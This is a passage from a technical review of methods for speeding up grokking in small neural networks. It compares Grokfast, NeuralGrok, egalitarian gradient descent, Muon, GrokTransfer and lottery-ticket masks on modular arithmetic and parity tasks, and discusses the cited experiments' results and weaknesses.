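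Howe's baseline median comes from ten runs and his Grokfast median from five, so his seed-by-seed comparison is fairer. All five Grokfast runs generalized faster than their baselines, with speed-ups from 1.2 to 2.3. The median time ratio was 0.77, a speed-up of 1.3. On this evidence, Grokfast is a consistent but modest improvement over AdamW with strong weight decay.

Weight decay may not be the only reason Howe's gain was small. He used the whole training set at every step, whereas Lee and colleagues used batches of 512 examples. Batches add noise that changes from step to step, and under Adam, Grokfast helps most when such noise is large, so it had less to suppress in Howe's full-batch training. AdamW also applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so Grokfast couldn't have helped by weakening the decay. Howe used α = 0.98 and λ = 2 without retuning them for his network, which may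 also have reduced the speedup.

The small gain isn't specific to Howe's transformer, since Grokfast also barely helped Walker and colleagues' feed-forward network on modular addition.

Grokfast also didn't help when combined with Howe's contrastive loss. At λ = 2, none of ten runs generalized. At λ = 0.2, five of ten did, compared with eight without Grokfast. Howe suggests that the usual strength suits the gradient of the cross-entropy loss but is too strong for that of the contrastive loss. He didn't tune the strengths of Grokfast and the contrastive loss together, so some combination may work.

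### Switching on a penalty after fitting

If much of Grokfast's headline gain comes from weight decay, a better schedule for the decay might do as well without a filter. In 2026, a user called josh tested this idea in *A Simple Method for Accelerating Grokking*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The method trains the network normally until training accuracy reaches 99%, then adds an L2 penalty to the loss:

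L + 0.01 · (sum of the squared weights)

The delay lets the network fit its data first, as GeomDR's late start does. Lee and colleagues' best schedule without decay also left the first 500 steps unchanged. josh first tried penalizing the nuclear norm, which also reduced the number of steps needed, but each step took 258 times as long.

The post compares the delayed penalty with Grokfast in Grokfast's own code, on four modular operations with a limit of 2,000 steps. After tuning both methods, josh found the delayed penalty faster on addition and subtraction and about equal on multiplication. On division, Grokfast didn't generalize within the limit. josh also points out that Grokfast's baseline has no weight decay, and that a baseline with decay generalized after about 2,000 steps. Against that baseline, Grokfast's 910 steps would be a speed-up of about 2.2 times, though the baseline came from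 different code.

This evidence is weaker than the other comparisons because it comes from an informal post, which reports similar results across several seeds but doesn't describe them fully. A commenter asked for tests with larger and smaller models and other penalty strengths. Test accuracy was also unstable after generalization, so the method might look worse if measured by when accuracy stays above the threshold rather than when it first crosses it. The penalty's gradient is 0.02 times each weight, twice the decay that Lee and colleagues found unstable without their filter. josh suggests weakening the penalty over time, which might keep the early gain and avoid the later drops in accuracy.

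### Learning the transformation instead

Grokfast applies the same filter to every weight and every task. Zhou and colleagues' NeuralGrok instead trains a small auxiliary network, the amplifier, to decide how strongly each entry of the gradient should count. It sets aside one fiftieth of the training pairs, about 94 for a task modulo 97, and uses them to judge whether its changes help. The test pairs play no part. Training alternates between two loops:

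1. In the inner loop, compute the gradient on the other 98% of the training pairs, transform it with the amplifier, and update the main network.
2. Every few steps, copy the main network and give the copy one update with the transformed gradient.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the pairs set aside, and adjust the amplifier to lower that loss. Then return to the inner loop.

The transformation is

p = softmax(A(g))

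g′ = c · (p ∘ g) / ‖p ∘ g‖

where A is the amplifier, ∘ multiplies matching entries, and c fixes the length of the result, usually at 1. For example, if two gradient entries are 3 and 4 and the amplifier gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their products are 2.4 and 0.8. Rescaling to length 1 gives about 0.95 and 0.32. The first entry now counts for more, although it started out smaller. Because the softmax weights are all positive, the amplifier can't reverse the sign of any entry.

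In the published code, the amplifier processes each gradient entry separately, using only its current value. Without values from earlier steps, it cannot distinguish slow components from fast ones, so any success it has is not evidence for Grokfast's premise.

NeuralGrok reached 95% test accuracy first on three of the four simpler tasks. On subtraction, Grokfast-EMA was slightly faster.

| Task | Ordinary training (steps) | NeuralGrok (steps) | Speed-up |
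|---|---|---|---|
| a + b mod 97 | 1,650 | 900 | 1.8 |
| a − b mod 97 | 4,330 | 1,467 | 3.0 |
| a × b mod 97 | 1,280 | 918 | 1.4 |
| a² − b mod 97 | 4,820 | 1,845 | 2.6 |
| ac + bd − e mod 7 | None within 1,000,000 | 1,896 | – |

Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary training could learn the last task without an amplifier once they rescaled every gradient to length 1. This weakens what looks like the strongest case for the amplifier, since ordinary training without rescaling failed even to fit the data. On addition, rescaling also removed most of the swings in test accuracy, which otherwise moved between nearly 100% and below 5% after generalization. The table leaves out rescaling alone, so it doesn't show how much the learned weights add to it.

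Rescaling could help by keeping the gradient from vanishing after the model fits the training data. Adam's running average v then doesn't decay towards zero, which prevents the sudden huge steps that Barron and colleagues described. If the optimizer adds weight decay to the gradient, rescaling also keeps the decay from dominating the update. NeuralGrok was fairly insensitive to the chosen gradient length c. On addition, it reached perfect test accuracy after about 1,300 steps for any c from 0.2 to 1, and after 2,320 steps at c = 2.

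Zhou and colleagues attribute the speed-up to lower complexity, which they measure by −Σ|g| ln|g| over the gradient entries g. This measure rose while the network memorized and fell while it generalized. But it also falls when all the entries become very small, as they do once a network fits its data well. The timing is therefore weak evidence that lower complexity caused the generalization.

The learned amplifier doesn't transfer well between tasks. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on other operations and reused it for subtraction, generalization was still clearly delayed. Each new task therefore needs its own amplifier, so the compute needed to train it matters.

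They report no training times, but the published code suggests that the method needs a lot of computation. Its amplifier has hidden layers 512 units wide by default. With the three layers used for the simpler tasks, it needs about 260,000 multiplications per gradient entry at each step. An ordinary forward and backward pass on 512 sequences of five symbols needs roughly 8,000 per weight. If the amplifier processes the gradient of every weight, it takes over 30 times as much arithmetic as the training step it modifies, and the outer loop adds more. Training would then probably be slower overall, even if it took only a half or a third as many steps.

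## Does moving equally fast in every gradient direction work?

Grokfast splits the gradient by how quickly it changes over time, while another family of methods splits it by direction and moves the weights equally fast along weak and strong directions. Networks trained this way usually generalize in fewer steps, but the speedup over AdamW is often only about 1.5-fold, and many later lose their test accuracy.

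The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient G. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

G = USVᵀ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's inputs, and the matching u is a pattern in its outputs. The singular value s is the gradient's strength along that pair, which is called a singular direction. If the singular values are 3 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights 30 times as fast along the first direction as along the second. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob found a large imbalance of this kind throughout the training of a two-layer network on addition modulo 97.

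### A weak feature that delays generalization

They use a two-feature example to show how such an imbalance can cause a delay. Each input has a strong feature x₁ with variance 1 and a weak feature x₂ with variance ε. The correct answer is the sign of x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant. The training examples are easy because x₁ is always at least s away from zero. In the test examples, x₁ is close to zero, so a small contribution from x₂ can flip the model's answer. The model answers with the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns by gradient descent on the squared error.

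With many examples, the two weights evolve almost independently. After k steps, a weight's distance from its best value is its starting distance times

(1 − ηv)^k

where η is the learning rate and v is the average square of that weight's feature in the training data. For the weak feature, v = ε, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 2.3/(ηε) steps. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, that is about 2,300 steps.

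Suppose s = 3 and w₂ starts at 3. The best value of w₁ is then about 0.3, and w₁ gets there within a few steps because v is almost 11 for the strong feature. In the training examples, x₁ now contributes at least 0.9 to the output and x₂ typically about 0.3, so the model gets nearly all of them right. But it gets every test example wrong where x₂ has the opposite sign to x₁ and a larger magnitude, until w₂ falls from 3 to below w₁, at about 0.3, which takes the 2,300 steps. If w₂ had started below 0.3, there would have been no such delay.

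The remedy in this example is to multiply the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, which divides each weight's gradient by its own v. Each step then multiplies both errors by 1 − η, whatever ε is. At η = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 22 steps.

This remedy requires a nonzero gradient, so it couldn't help in the unconstrained directions of Xu, Vardi and Safran's ridge-regression model, where the gradient is zero.

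### Egalitarian gradient descent

For a neural network, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob replace each layer's gradient matrix by

(GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G = UVᵀ

Egalitarian gradient descent (EGD) keeps the singular directions of the gradient matrix G and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. It is related to natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions respond to its weights. If GGᵀ stands in for that matrix, as the EGD paper proposes, natural gradient descent turns singular values of 3 and 0.1 into 0.33 and 10, so the weakest direction moves fastest, while EGD turns both into 1.

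The two-feature example motivates this update but doesn't test it. That model has a single output, so its gradient is one vector with one singular value. EGD would rescale the vector to length 1 and leave the imbalance between the features unchanged. The example instead relies on the inverse covariance, which EGD doesn't use.

EGD also changes the length of each step. If G has 100 nonzero singular values, UVᵀ has length 10, however small G is. So the weights keep moving after the network has fitted its data and the gradient has nearly vanished. An improvement over plain gradient descent could come from this change in step length as well as from the equal speeds.

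The main tests used two-layer ReLU networks trained on half the table. The results for addition modulo 97 were:

| Method | Epochs to 95% test accuracy | Time per epoch (ms) | Total time (s) | Speed-up in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5,392 | 29.1 | 156.9 | 1 |
| EGD, exact decomposition | 116 | 94.4 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| EGD, randomized, rank 128 | 139 | 82.8 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| EGD, randomized, rank 64 | 237 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
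| Column normalization | 328 | 30.6 | 10.3 | 15.2 |

EGD needed 46 times fewer epochs, but the decomposition made each epoch about three times as long. The randomized version projects the gradient onto a small random subspace before decomposing it, and keeps only as many directions as the chosen rank. Column normalization skips the decomposition and divides each column of G by its length. It needed the most epochs of the four variants but took the least total time.

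The baseline is weak. It is plain SGD with a weight decay of 0.0001, and the paper lists only one learning rate, 0.7, for the task. At the same learning rate, EGD can take far longer steps than SGD once the gradient is small. A fairer baseline would rescale each gradient to the length of EGD's update without changing its direction, since rescaling alone made a large difference in one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks. The table also gives only one figure per method and doesn't show how much runs varied.

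In the preprint *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) show that moving equally fast in every gradient direction doesn't always remove the delay. They trained one-hidden-layer networks on addition modulo 31, updating the hidden weights with UVᵀ rescaled to length 1 and the output weights with the gradient rescaled to length 1. The hidden weights started large. In all 20 runs, training accuracy was perfect from step 4,500 to step 12,000, while test accuracy climbed from zero to above 90%. The training loss varied by less than 8% over this period. They chose their settings to study how features change while the loss is flat, not to speed up training, so the results don't show how short the delay could be.

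### Where EGD fails

EGD with exact decomposition always worked on three versions of sparse parity, which differ in how many bits determine the answer. The variants that need less compute were less reliable. The table shows the number of epochs to 95% test accuracy.

| Task | SGD | EGD, exact | EGD, best randomized rank | Column normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 relevant bits of 400 | 7,873 | 109 | 42 (rank 40) | 520 |
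| 3 relevant bits of 100 | 1,784 | 115 | 76 (rank 30) | 120 |
| 4 relevant bits of 50 | 5,273 | 254 | 176 (rank 30) | Failed |

The randomized version can beat the exact one, but only at the right rank. With two relevant bits, rank 40 was best and rank 30 took 424 epochs. With four, rank 30 was best and rank 40 failed. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob describe EGD as having no settings to tune, but this is true only of the exact version.

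On the multiplication task from the Grokfast experiments, EGD was applied to one feed-forward matrix of a transformer, and the result was passed to Adam. With the exact version of EGD, the network reached 95% test accuracy after 1,170 steps, but its accuracy was extremely unstable. A randomized decomposition of rank 36 made training stable and reduced this to 980 steps, compared with 910 for Grokfast.

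The instability probably occurs because the weakest directions of a gradient contain mostly noise from the choice of batch. Exact EGD raises this noise to the same strength as the strongest signal, while a low-rank version leaves most of it out. Adam then divides every entry by its own √v, so the final update no longer moves equally fast in every direction.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob recommend switching back to ordinary training once accuracy on held-out data passes a threshold. This saves time, but the check requires labelled data. Runs that follow this advice also provide little evidence about how prolonged EGD affects a network that has already generalized.

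### Muon

Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, equalizes the directions of the momentum instead of those of the latest gradient. *NorMuon* (2025), a paper on a later variant, gives the basic update as

M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t

W_t = W_{t−1} − η · orth(M_t)

where μ sets how long past gradients count and orth replaces a matrix USVᵀ by approximately UVᵀ. Averaging over steps before equalizing should reduce the noise in the weak directions. Muon usually trains only the matrices inside the network and leaves the embedding and the output matrix to AdamW.

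Muon avoids the costly decomposition with Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by its overall length to get X, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each pass keeps the singular directions and changes every singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. With the standard coefficients a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, three example values change as follows:

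| Singular value at the start | After one iteration | After five iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

After one iteration, the strongest direction is still about 24 times as strong as the weakest. Five iterations, the usual number, make the three values nearly equal. They don't reach 1, but they all fall short by about the same factor, so the learning rate can compensate.

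*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) studies a simpler problem, in which two matrices P and Q are trained so that PQᵀ matches a fixed target. From small starting weights, gradient descent learns slowly, passing from one plateau to the next. Muon learns all the target's main singular directions at the same rate, so those with the smallest singular values finish first. The problem has no test set, so the result supports the idea that Muon learns weak directions sooner, but not that those directions generalize.

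Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) first measured Muon's effect on grokking in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*. They trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks and a parity task, each with three variants of the softmax. Across all conditions, validation accuracy took an average of 153 epochs to reach 95% with AdamW and 103 with Muon, a 1.5-fold speed-up. They gave both optimizers equivalent weight decay but don't report the learning rates or the number of seeds, so readers can't check how well either was tuned. The networks trained on 50% to 80% of each task's examples, which makes the delay before they generalize short even with AdamW.

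### Which part of Muon helps?

Muon often multiplies its update by √(rows/columns) when a matrix has more rows than columns, so a matrix with four times as many rows as columns takes steps twice as long. Tveit and colleagues credited both orthogonalization and control of the update's size with speeding up grokking. Wang tested orthogonalization and this scale factor separately, training a one-layer transformer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 with five seeds per version. A run counted as grokking when it reached 95% test accuracy.

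| Optimizer for the hidden matrices | Mean first crossing (steps) | Mean stable crossing (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Muon, five iterations | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Muon, five iterations, no scale factor | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Muon, three iterations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Muon, one iteration | 1,544 | 3,136 |
| Momentum with scale factor, not orthogonalized | 3,088 | 4,932 |

Removing the scale factor did no harm, while removing orthogonalization made the network slower than with AdamW, though not by a statistically significant amount. Wang concludes that orthogonalization causes the speedup. But removing it also removed the control over step length, because Newton–Schulz starts by dividing the momentum by its length. The version without orthogonalization kept the same learning rate, which may have suited it badly.

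A later experiment suggests that the learning rate matters. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, also removed both the division and the iterations, then searched for a new learning rate. Three runs at a rate of 0.3 all generalized after 3,100 steps, compared with 5,400 for their selected Muon setting. The runs differ in hardware and numerical precision rather than in listed seeds, so they may amount to little more than one independent result. All three later broke down when the loss became non-finite, after about 23,000 to 24,500 steps. They still show that a network can generalize early without orthogonalization, so Wang's ablation doesn't settle where Muon's gain comes from.

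The advantage also depends on the task. Wang repeated the comparison on subtraction and multiplication with five seeds and a budget of 15,000 steps. These are mean first crossings:

| Optimizer | Subtraction (steps) | Multiplication (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,850 | 2,250 |
| Muon, five iterations | 8,925 (4 of 5 runs) | 1,850 |
| Muon, five iterations, no scale factor | 6,230 | 1,710 |
| Muon, one iteration, no scale factor | 5,040 | 1,390 |

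Standard Muon was clearly slower than AdamW on subtraction. Wang blames the scale factor and writes that the versions without it beat both AdamW and standard Muon. In the table, only the one-iteration version beat both. With five iterations and no scale factor, the network was still slightly slower than with AdamW.

### First crossing against stable crossing

In a further comparison on addition with eight seeds, Muon with a single Newton–Schulz iteration and no scale factor was the fastest to reach 95% test accuracy, but it usually didn't stay there. It first reached 95% after 1,395 steps (24 seconds), compared with 1,750 steps (33 seconds) for standard Muon and 2,388 steps (40 seconds) for AdamW. In six of the eight runs, test accuracy later collapsed, to as low as 23%. It took 3,800 steps on average to reach 95% stably, compared with 1,750 for standard Muon.

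Wang hypothesizes that one iteration leaves the directions too unequal, so weight decay lets the network drift away from the general solution. If so, larger steps should make the collapses worse, which is consistent with the data. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the one-iteration version was stable and crossed the threshold after 4,875 steps, compared with 5,481 for standard Muon. At 0.003, every version relapsed.

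The learning rate affected the first crossing more than the choice of optimizer did. Raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 moved its first crossing from step 2,381 to step 838, slightly earlier than Muon's at step 881. But AdamW's mean stable crossing came at step 7,769, later than Muon's at step 6,631.

Stable crossing also has a drawback, because it depends on how long the experiment lasts. In Wang's main comparison at a learning rate of 0.001, no standard Muon run relapsed. In the learning-rate sweep, which used four seeds, standard Muon at that rate had the same mean first crossing of 1,856 steps but a mean stable crossing of 4,744. The sweep may have run longer, giving networks more chances to relapse.

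### Why trained networks lose their accuracy

Janati and colleagues trained for much longer, up to 100,000 steps. Their one-layer transformer had no normalization layers and was trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. They counted a network as having generalized at the first of five consecutive evaluations with at least 95% test accuracy. Across five seeds, the median time to generalize was 8,300 steps with AdamW and 5,400 with Muon, a 1.54-fold speed-up.

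For AdamW, they chose the fastest setting that stayed above 95% in a single-seed search. No Muon setting stayed above 95%, so they chose the fastest one. AdamW's fastest setting took 6,300 steps and Muon's took 5,400, a speed-up of only 1.17, but that AdamW setting failed to reach lasting generalization on three of five seeds. Muon's clearest advantage was consistency, as its five runs generalized within 100 steps of one another, while AdamW's ranged from 4,000 to 11,700 steps.

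The gap between Muon and AdamW widened in variants of the experiment. With modulus 97, AdamW took 31,000 steps to generalize and Muon took 6,300. In a four-layer network, Muon generalized after 52,600 steps, while AdamW still had not by step 300,000. Both optimizers kept the settings selected for the original experiment, so part of the gap may reflect how well those settings transferred.

All nine Muon settings in the search generalized but later lost test accuracy, in the worst cases to below 1%. Four of the seven AdamW settings that generalized also lost accuracy later. With the selected Muon setting, test accuracy fell below 95% in 137 to 321 evaluations per seed, compared with at most two for AdamW. If the comparison used stable crossing over 100,000 steps, Muon would lose much or all of its lead.

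To find the damaging update, Janati and colleagues saved five networks just before and just after a collapse and swapped parts between the two versions. The old output matrix still worked with the new hidden features, but the new output matrix failed even with the old features. Fitting a new output layer to the training examples restored collapsed networks to at least 98.2% test accuracy, so the hidden features still contained what the networks had learned about addition.

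AdamW, not Muon, trains the output matrix in these networks. The evidence points to the following chain:

1. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero over all answers. When the loss is almost zero, float32 rounding breaks this balance and adds a small error shared by all the answers.
2. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its own √v, so the shared error produces different updates for different answers.
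3. The hidden vectors have a very large average, with a length above 10,000. A small change in the output matrix, multiplied by this average, shifts the logits by the same amounts for every input and can push the wrong answer to the top.

Adding the step 3 shift alone to the old network's logits reproduced the test accuracy of each collapse to within 0.33 percentage points. The earlier causal links are less certain because the growth of the average and Adam's past gradients affect each other.

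Muon may contribute to the collapses by continuing to move the hidden matrices. Shortly before one collapse, their gradient had a length of about one millionth, yet Muon's steps were still about 0.15 long. Taking large steps even when the gradient is tiny can help during the plateau, but it also keeps changing a network that has nothing left to learn. However, all five networks still collapsed after Janati and colleagues cut Muon's learning rate tenfold.

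Computing the cross-entropy more accurately, much as Barron and colleagues do, prevented collapse in all five networks up to step 100,000. Freezing the embeddings and the output matrix about 2,000 steps after generalization also prevented collapse in all five runs where it was tried. In networks with a normalization layer, however, all four new runs collapsed despite the more accurate cross-entropy, this time because of updates to the embedding.

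### Is equal speed the best choice?

Equal speed in the raw gradient directions ignores how much the inputs vary, which caused the delay in the two-feature example. Che (2026), in *Second-Order Muon Done Right*, a single-author preprint from NVIDIA, brings this information back in. The method, Go-Muon, estimates the average size and overlap of a layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs. With A and B as the two resulting matrices, it replaces Muon's update by

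B^(−1/4) · orth(B^(−1/4) M A^(−1/4)) · A^(−1/4)

and rescales the result to the usual length. Directions in which the inputs vary little now move faster than the others. Refreshing A and B only every four steps limits the extra cost.

Che compared Go-Muon with Muon on a three-layer transformer trained on half the modular addition table. The criterion was five consecutive evaluations with at least 99% test accuracy. Go-Muon met it after 290 steps with modulus 103 and 220 steps with modulus 107, while Muon took 2,320 and 4,520. Both fitted the training data after about 65 steps. These are speed-ups of 8 and 20.5 times, but each comes from a single seed, and Che tried only two learning rates per optimizer and chose between them using these same runs. Muon did better at the lower of its two rates, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap.

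The larger speed-up also depends on which crossing of 99% is counted. The Go-Muon run with modulus 107 later fell back below 99% and was still dipping below it at step 4,470. Its stable crossing therefore came no earlier than step 4,480, at most 40 steps before Muon met the criterion at step 4,520.

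## What do embeddings or weights taken from another model change?

Giving a network some general features before training starts can remove most of the delay before it generalizes. These features can come from a formula or from another network that has already learned them, so someone has to know the solution or train the other network first. Grokfast, Muon and similar methods instead aim to make the network build its general features sooner during training.

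### How much an embedding can do

In their tuned runs on addition modulo 113, Xu and colleagues compared four fixed ways of representing the input numbers. They scaled every vector to length 1.

| Embedding | What represents each number | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | A coordinate of its own, so all numbers are equally far apart | Clear |
| GPT | 128 entries from an OpenAI text-embedding model | Clear |
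| Binary | Its binary digits | Reduced, with steady progress in test accuracy |
| Fourier | Sines and cosines at seven frequencies | None |

The general information about numbers in the GPT vectors didn't help. Binary digits carry information about order, which helps with addition because raising a by 1 raises the answer by 1. In multiplication, raising a by 1 changes the answer by b, and the binary embedding did not soften the late jump there. An embedding therefore has to suit the operation, and choosing Fourier features by hand requires knowing how the network will solve the task.

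Xu and colleagues also measured how quickly each network's tangent kernel changed. This kernel describes how a weight update for one example affects the outputs for others, and it stays almost constant in lazy training. The kernel changed similarly with all four embeddings, so a longer lazy phase doesn't explain why the one-hot network generalized late.

Learning an embedding may itself cause some of the delay. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, found that adding an embedding layer to feed-forward networks created a delay on modular arithmetic, while networks without one could generalize immediately. They propose two reasons:

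- A number's vector gets a gradient only when that number appears in the batch, while weight decay keeps shrinking it, so the vectors of rare numbers lag behind.
- The network multiplies the embedding by the next layer's weights, so each matrix gets only a small gradient while the other is small.

The first reason can't explain the delay in runs like Howe's, where every step uses all the training pairs and each number appears in dozens of them.

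### GrokTransfer

Xu and colleagues presented a method at ICLR 2025 that learns a suitable embedding from the training data. GrokTransfer has two steps:

1. Train a small network, with its own embedding A, until its accuracy on held-out data is well above chance.
2. Set the large network's embedding to A·B, where B is a random matrix, and train A, B and the rest of the large network together.

In the feed-forward experiments, A had 4 entries per number and B expanded them to 128. The large network's embedding could therefore have at most four independent directions, enough for the sines and cosines of two frequencies. Because the method transfers only the embedding, the two networks can have different architectures.

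The sharp late jump nearly disappeared on both addition and multiplication modulo 113. GrokTransfer adds another trainable matrix to the product that AlquBoj and colleagues blame for slow starts, so the embedding's contents seem to matter more than the number of matrices that produce it.

GrokTransfer also worked on sparse parity with 3 relevant bits out of 40. Xu and colleagues stopped the small network at 70% test accuracy and transferred its first layer to the large network, which then improved without a plateau. Two- and four-layer transformers already learned this task without a delay, so GrokTransfer had no delay to remove.

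### Why three neurons are enough

Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer can work on a version of the XOR task from the GrokAlign comparison, with 80,000 entries per input. The label is again the product of the first two entries, each 1 or −1, and every noise entry is 0.05 or −0.05. The squared length of the noise is 200 and that of the signal is 2, so a network can memorize examples by their noise. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons, trained on 400 examples, fitted them by epoch 5 but began to generalize only around epoch 80.

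A network with three ReLU neurons and no biases can reach at most 75% accuracy. An input and its negative have the same label, but a neuron that is active on one outputs zero on the other. Each label therefore needs two neurons that push the output towards it, so the network needs four in total.

The trained three-neuron network still found three of the four useful directions, which are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first two entries. The missing direction is always the negative of one of those three, so the large network can recover it by flipping that direction's sign.

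Suppose the small network has learned (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Without the noise, its weights turn inputs with label 1 into (0, 0, 2) or (0, 0, −2), and inputs with label −1 into (2, −2, 0) or (−2, 2, 0). These four points are easy to separate. A single neuron would not be enough, because it reduces each input to one number, and both labels occur on both sides of zero.

The theorem says that one gradient step is then enough for the large network to classify every training example correctly, with a test error of at most exp(−c·log² n) for some constant c. This holds with high probability when the number of training examples n is large. The proof also makes these assumptions, where ε is the size of the noise, p the number of entries per input, m the number of hidden neurons in the large network, v the size of its starting weights and C a constant above 1:

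- The small network has learned three of the four directions, and its weights on the noise entries have a norm of at most Cε√(p/n).
- The noise is weak: ε ≤ (n/(p·log³ n))^(1/4).
- The starting weights are small: v ≤ C/(log n)^(3/2).
- The learning rate lies between v√m/C and v√m.
- The large network is wide enough: m ≥ 2·log³ n.

With the experiment's 400 examples and 80,000 entries, the second condition allows noise of up to about 0.07, and the actual noise was 0.05.

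The theorem depends mostly on its first assumption, which comes from measurements of trained networks rather than from a proof. It therefore assumes that the small network has already found the signal. In the experiment, the small network's accuracy jumped only near epoch 100, later than the epoch at which the wide network began to generalize. On this task the transfer saves no epochs overall, but it saves computation because an epoch takes far less computation with three neurons than with 2,048.

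### What the transfer costs, and where the delay goes

Xu and colleagues also transferred an embedding from a small feed-forward network to an eight-layer transformer for addition modulo 113. They took the embedding when the small network first reached 30% test accuracy.

| Method | Small network (s) | Transformer (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrokTransfer | 2.8 | 71.1 | 73.9 |
| Training from scratch | – | 392.7 | 392.7 |

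This is a 5.3-fold speed-up in time, and the baseline is better tuned than most because the researchers searched a grid of 1,152 combinations of initial weight size, learning rate and weight decay for both methods. The table leaves out the time spent on that search and gives one time per method, without showing how much runs varied.

Xu and colleagues compared GrokTransfer with Grokfast on a two-layer transformer. The delay between reaching 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy was 46 epochs with GrokTransfer and 1,119 with Grokfast. The 46 epochs don't include training the small network, which they estimate took about 2,000 epochs to generalize. Those epochs take very little compute, but they add to the user's wait.

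In an ablation on modular addition, Xu and colleagues saved the small network's embedding at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000 and trained a large network from each for 10,000 epochs. The large network did better when the small network's test accuracy was higher at the time of saving. It reached near-perfect accuracy with little delay only when the small network had itself grokked. All eight embeddings had the same number of entries, so limiting the large network to a few directions can't explain the difference.

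GrokTransfer therefore removes the delay from the large network by moving much of the training to a smaller one that takes less time per epoch. In the eight-layer experiment, the researchers roughly estimate that the small network trained for 2,000 epochs and the transformer for 1,000, compared with 10,000 for a transformer trained from scratch. Training the small network took only 4% of GrokTransfer's total running time.

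The small network doesn't have to finish learning, since the transformer far exceeded the 30% accuracy at which it received the embedding. However, deciding when to stop training the small network requires labelled held-out data. The method also relies on finding a small network that can learn part of the task, and one that is too small may not learn enough.

### Frozen parts from a network that learned another task

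GrokTransfer takes its embedding from a network trained on the same task. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues instead reused parts of networks that had grokked a different operation (*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, 2024). They copied either the embedding or the body (everything between the embedding and the output matrix), froze it, and trained the rest. The networks were one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. The results are averages of three runs of up to 300,000 steps.

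Embeddings from addition sped up learning on subtraction, and vice versa. But a multiplication embedding could block generalization on addition even with 90% of the table as training data, and vice versa. The bodies from addition and multiplication, however, helped each other's tasks. This fits *The Discrete-Log Clock*, in which a transformer multiplies by adding logarithms. Multiplication needs the numbers in a different order around the circle, but it can then use the same addition step.

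For other operations, the table shows the smallest share of all possible pairs at which networks generalized. The researchers tried shares from 30% to 90%.

| New task | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition body | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | Failed | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | Failed | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
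| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | Failed | 70% | Failed |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| a³ + ab | 90% | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Transferred embeddings or weights mostly helped on the two simplest expressions and mostly hurt on the cubic ones. A poorly chosen embedding can be worse than a random one, because networks with frozen random embeddings still generalized on addition, subtraction and multiplication. The multiplication embedding consisted largely of cosines, which have the same value for a and −a. An addition network that uses it may therefore have difficulty telling 5 from 92, which is −5 modulo 97.

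These failures don't always mean that two tasks need different algorithms. Furuta and colleagues froze the body of a network trained on subtraction, and it failed even when they reused it for subtraction. That body had already worked for the task, so the difficulty must be in training a new embedding and output matrix around it. Freezing may also make reuse look less effective than it is. GrokTransfer lets the copied embedding keep changing, which might allow a network to correct a poor start.

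This approach requires a network that has already grokked a related operation, and the user must know which parts of the network to keep. The results on polynomials show that this is hard to judge from the formulas.

### Keeping only the right connections

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, transferred a pattern of connections without the trained weights themselves. They used the procedure from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can learn well on its own:

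1. Train a network until it generalizes.
2. Mark the 60% of weights with the smallest absolute values for removal.
3. Return the other weights to their initial values and train again without the marked ones.

On addition modulo 67, the second network's test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as its training accuracy. The result also held for a transformer, other modular operations, sparse parity and handwritten digits.

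The mask had to come from a network that had already generalized. Masks taken before epoch 25,000 did not lead to full generalization, but later ones did. The method therefore saves no time, because it first needs a complete slow run of the same network from the same initial weights. It is still useful as an experiment on what the network lacks during the plateau.

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from the masked network's lower initial norm or from its smaller number of weights. They scaled complete networks down to the same norm, but these generalized much later than the masked network. They also removed the same number of weights at random or by three established methods that choose a mask before training, and none of the resulting networks generalized faster than the complete network. Which connections are kept therefore matters more than their number or the initial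 norm.

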